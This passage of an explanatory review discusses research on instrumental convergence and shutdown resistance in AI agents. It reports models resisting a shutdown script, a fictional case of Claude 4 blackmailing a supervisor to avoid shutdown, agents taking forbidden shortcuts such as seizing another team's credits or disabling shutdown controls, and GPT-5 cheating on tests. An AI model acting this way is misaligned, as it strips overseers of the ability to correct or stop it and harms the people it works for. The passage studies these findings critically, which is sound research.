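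The peak is uncertain, because two judging models agreed on only 55 percent of the responses at that stage, compared with 88 percent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of responses, which might have cut some answers short if the later versions reasoned at greater length. A model that writes about avoiding shutdown also might not try to avoid it.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for inconsistent decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing another system but, given the same evidence, oppose its own replacement. This would suggest a bias toward itself, but it wouldn't show whether the model valued survival for its own sake or as a means to something else.

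*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examines what agents did rather than what they wrote. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official procedure was to scale the service down and request an extension, while the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling a shutdown control or using an account with more computing power. Across all versions of the tasks, agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

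| Version of the tasks | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The best evidence of instrumental reasoning comes from the two versions that allowed the shortcut. Agents took it much more often when it would help with the task, which would be surprising if they were moving money or disabling controls for its own sake. When the official procedure was blocked, the agents again had a task with no legitimate solution. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 then took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

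A later review of the records confirmed 83 shortcuts, 74 of which came after the agent had tried the official procedure. But two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all the shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues supports the claim that some current agents break rules because doing so helps with the task at hand. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and they don't claim to have confirmed the broader instrumental convergence thesis.

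### Thorstad on resistance to shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. In one fictional scenario, Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Thorstad denies that such evidence gives much reason to expect future systems to resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

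He concentrates on an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

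An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad gives four reasons for caution. Nothing in the experiment would have caused serious harm. It was a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instruction came from one model. When a team at Google DeepMind explained more clearly how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether, even when told that a newer model would replace them.

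He also compares the models to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model may prefer to keep solving problems until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to shut down.

The best reply is that an agent can follow the logic of instrumental convergence and still give more weight to an instruction. Shutdown would have interrupted the models' task, so they had an instrumental reason to avoid it. When the DeepMind team asked models to shut down only after finishing their task, the models always complied. This counts against a desire to survive for its own sake, but it is what we would expect if they had resisted shutdown in order to finish the task. People can forbid a harmful subgoal after seeing it, but they may not think of every other harmful action that would help with a task.

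This reply is convincing as an interpretation of the experiment, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about catastrophe. A model that puts a few math problems ahead of an unclear shutdown notice might still put human lives ahead of the problems. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would frustrate many of an agent's possible final goals. To predict resistance in such a case, we would need to know how much weight the agent gives to human welfare and people's requests.

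### Do current systems have fixed final goals?

Some of these results fit the earlier formula for an agent that weighs the benefit of a subgoal against other things it values. Blocking the official procedure made the shortcut much more useful, and the agents took it about nine times as often. Raising the stakes made no difference, which isn't surprising because the official procedure still worked, so the shortcut could hardly improve the chance of success, however much success was worth. Raising the stakes with the official procedure blocked would be a better test.

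But agents did not take the forbidden shortcut in 82 percent of the runs with a blocked procedure. We could explain this by saying that they put a high value on following rules, though we could explain almost any behavior if we were free to choose an agent's values after seeing what it does. The model of fixed final goals helps us predict behavior only if we can work out the values in one situation and use them in the next.

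Current systems often fail this test. A few sentences of instructions can change GPT-5's rate of cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent, which makes it hard to say how much it values passing tests. These systems seem to have learned several tendencies, such as finishing tasks, obeying rules and reporting problems, and the situation affects which one they act on. A fixed goal of following instructions could also explain why different instructions produce different behavior, but it would not easily explain why many agents broke explicit rules to finish their tasks.

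An agent like this could still pursue the usual subgoals without having any goal that lasts from one task to the next. Some people who work on AI safety think this is still dangerous, because each new task could lead the agent back to the same subgoals. Others are more optimistic, because people could include limits in the instructions for each task. Whether such limits are enough depends on how reliably agents obey them. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When reminded of the rules, they still took it in 4 of 18 runs.
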